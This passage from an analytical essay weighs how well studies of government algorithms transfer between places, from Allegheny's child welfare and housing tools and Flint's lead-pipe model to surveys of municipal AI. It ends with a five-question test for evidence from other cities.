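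The results of a field experiment seem to conflict with this. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that giving child protection workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The size of the reduction was uncertain and depended on the method of analysis.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children at similar risk is 10 percentage points when workers decide alone, 6 when they have a tool, and 15 when the tool decides alone. Stapleton and colleagues compared the tool alone with workers who use it, which in this example would show that workers narrow the gap from 15 points to 6. The experiment compared workers with and without the tool, which would show that the tool narrows the gap from 10 points to 6. If a county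 automated the decision based only on the experiment, the gap would widen to 15 points.

Workers elsewhere may also respond differently. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of child welfare screening with erroneous scores, found no racial difference in workers' willingness to follow recommendations that would compound earlier injustices. If workers seldom change a decision because of a score, as Wildeman found, a tool will have little effect on disparities, whatever its effect in Allegheny. *Better Together?* calls for research in places where families, workers' beliefs and training differ.

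Another county would also need data like Allegheny's. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes a second tool there, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which the county uses in its housing services. The tool predicts three outcomes over the next 12 months: a jail stay, a hospital stay for mental health or addiction, and at least four emergency room visits. It draws on a county data warehouse that combines records from the jail, the courts, child welfare, health services and homelessness programmes. A county that keeps these records in separate systems, or can't legally combine them, couldn't run the tool even if it had the code.

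The label also depends on the state, because the two health outcomes count only care paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, and states differ in whom they cover. If a state covers fewer adults, its data would include fewer of these visits among people who are just as ill. The county built the tool with the Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, so it clearly could use expertise from elsewhere, though it still needed local records.

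Los Angeles County uses records from several agencies to predict which households are at high risk of losing their homes, then contacts them and offers assistance. Dedyaev reports less homelessness among participants than among similar households that received no help. A county that copied the predictions but had no money for the assistance would have little reason to expect the same result.

Allegheny also arranged more checks than many governments do. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), the county had researchers analyse the screening tool's ethics before it went into use, and an independent evaluation later measured its impact. A county that adopts a similar tool can learn from both studies, but it can't count them as checks on its own tool, because both covered different families, different workers and perhaps a different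 version of the model.

### Which governments researchers study

Studies of how governments behave usually rely on interviews and documents, and single-city studies can trace a decision through its stages. Route Fifty reports that in Flint, AECOM was due to start in October 2017 but did not get a signed contract until 28 December, so it never worked alongside the previous team. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's builders, sent the firm's project manager five emails between January and May 2018 and got no answer. The manager said AECOM had received only a heat map of the city, while Schwartz said the researchers had offered a score for every address.

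The detailed account of Flint shows how a city can lose a working model when it changes contractors, whereas a survey would probably have recorded only that Flint had stopped using the model. Any city can guard against this by writing a handover period into its contracts. One case is enough to show that such a loss can happen, so the finding is useful even if nobody knows how often it does.

A single case can't show how common something is, and often can't separate its causes. In 2018, for example, Flint changed its contractor, its rules for choosing homes and, partway through the year, its method of inspection. Researchers also tend to study places that are easy to reach. In *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) make this criticism of research on the people who build models, which mostly covers large technology companies and universities. They interviewed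 17 people elsewhere, only one of whom worked in a city's analytics office. Several companies turned them down, saying they didn't "do" machine learning, though some organisations that said this did use it. City governments that don't recognise their own tools as AI could be left out of research in the same way.

Studying more cities helps only if the researchers choose them well. Jonk and Iren chose small, medium and large Dutch municipalities, along with an organisation that serves seven others. They selected from municipalities already in contact with the national association of municipalities about data analytics, so all of them had shown some interest. Even a "small" municipality in their study could have nearly 50,000 residents, which would be large in Pennsylvania.

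The selection weakens only some of Jonk and Iren's findings. Only one of the eight organisations said it explicitly used data science, and none had a budget or staff specifically for it. If interested municipalities had done so little by 2021, the others had probably done even less. One municipality also reported that its welfare fraud system had cut staff time by 95% without becoming less effective, but this is weak evidence of what others would achieve, because it is a keen municipality's account of its own success.

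Interviews with city managers in Australia and the US drew on a more skewed sample. In 2020, researchers invited 132 managers and interviewed 14, who needed a reasonably good understanding and experience of AI to qualify. They came from eight cities with strong plans for AI and other urban technology. The interviews can show what experienced managers worry about, such as biased training data, but not how well prepared a typical city is. Only three of the 14 were American, which is too few to support a comparison between the two countries.

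Dedyaev's review of US cases is broader, with ten each from the federal, state and municipal levels. Eight of the ten municipal cases mainly supported services, and the other two detected building code violations and targeted people with overdue water bills. Dedyaev concludes that a government's level influences how it uses AI. That may be right, but more police cases could have changed the pattern. All ten municipal tools were also in active use, so the group includes no abandoned project like New York's MyCity chatbot. Some of the benefits were only forecasts, including a 50% cut in the time Seattle takes to issue building permits.

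Dedyaev doubts that the pattern would hold in countries with a centralised government or under European Union rules, and thinks it more likely to hold in other federal countries such as Canada and Australia. These limits are sensible, but they cover only differences between countries. Seattle may have more in common with a large Canadian city than with a village in Ohio, even though Seattle and the village have the same federal government.

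The seven-city purchasing study and the Swiss comparison also relied on organisations that were willing to talk, and the purchasing study leaned towards large cities. The interviews still revealed serious gaps in how well-staffed cities govern AI, and smaller governments probably have at least as many. The successes of well-staffed cities are harder to generalise, because a review process that works in San José depends on a privacy office that most boroughs are unlikely ever to have.

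### A short test for evidence from elsewhere

A reader can ask five questions of any study from another city:

1. Is the claim about a model's accuracy, an effect on services, or how governments behave?
2. How did this place get into the study, and would that make the result look better or worse than usual?
3. What did the result depend on there, including the base rate, data, law, staff and follow-up?
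4. Which of those conditions can the reader's own city check cheaply?
5. Has anyone without a stake in the result found the same thing somewhere else?

Officials in a borough of 6,000 people might read about Flint and consider using a lead pipe model. Flint's hit rate measures how well crews found hazardous pipes, and it comes from a city with an unusual amount of lead, a large public budget and university researchers who helped for free. The borough can't reproduce most of those conditions, but it can estimate what share of its homes have lead pipes. Inspecting 50 randomly chosen homes at Flint's lowest price of $250 each would cost $12,500. If none of them has a lead pipe, the true share is probably below 6%. At 6%, if a model caught 70% of the lead pipes and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones, only about three in ten flagged homes would have lead pipes. The borough might then do better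 to spend its money on more inspections, starting with its oldest houses.
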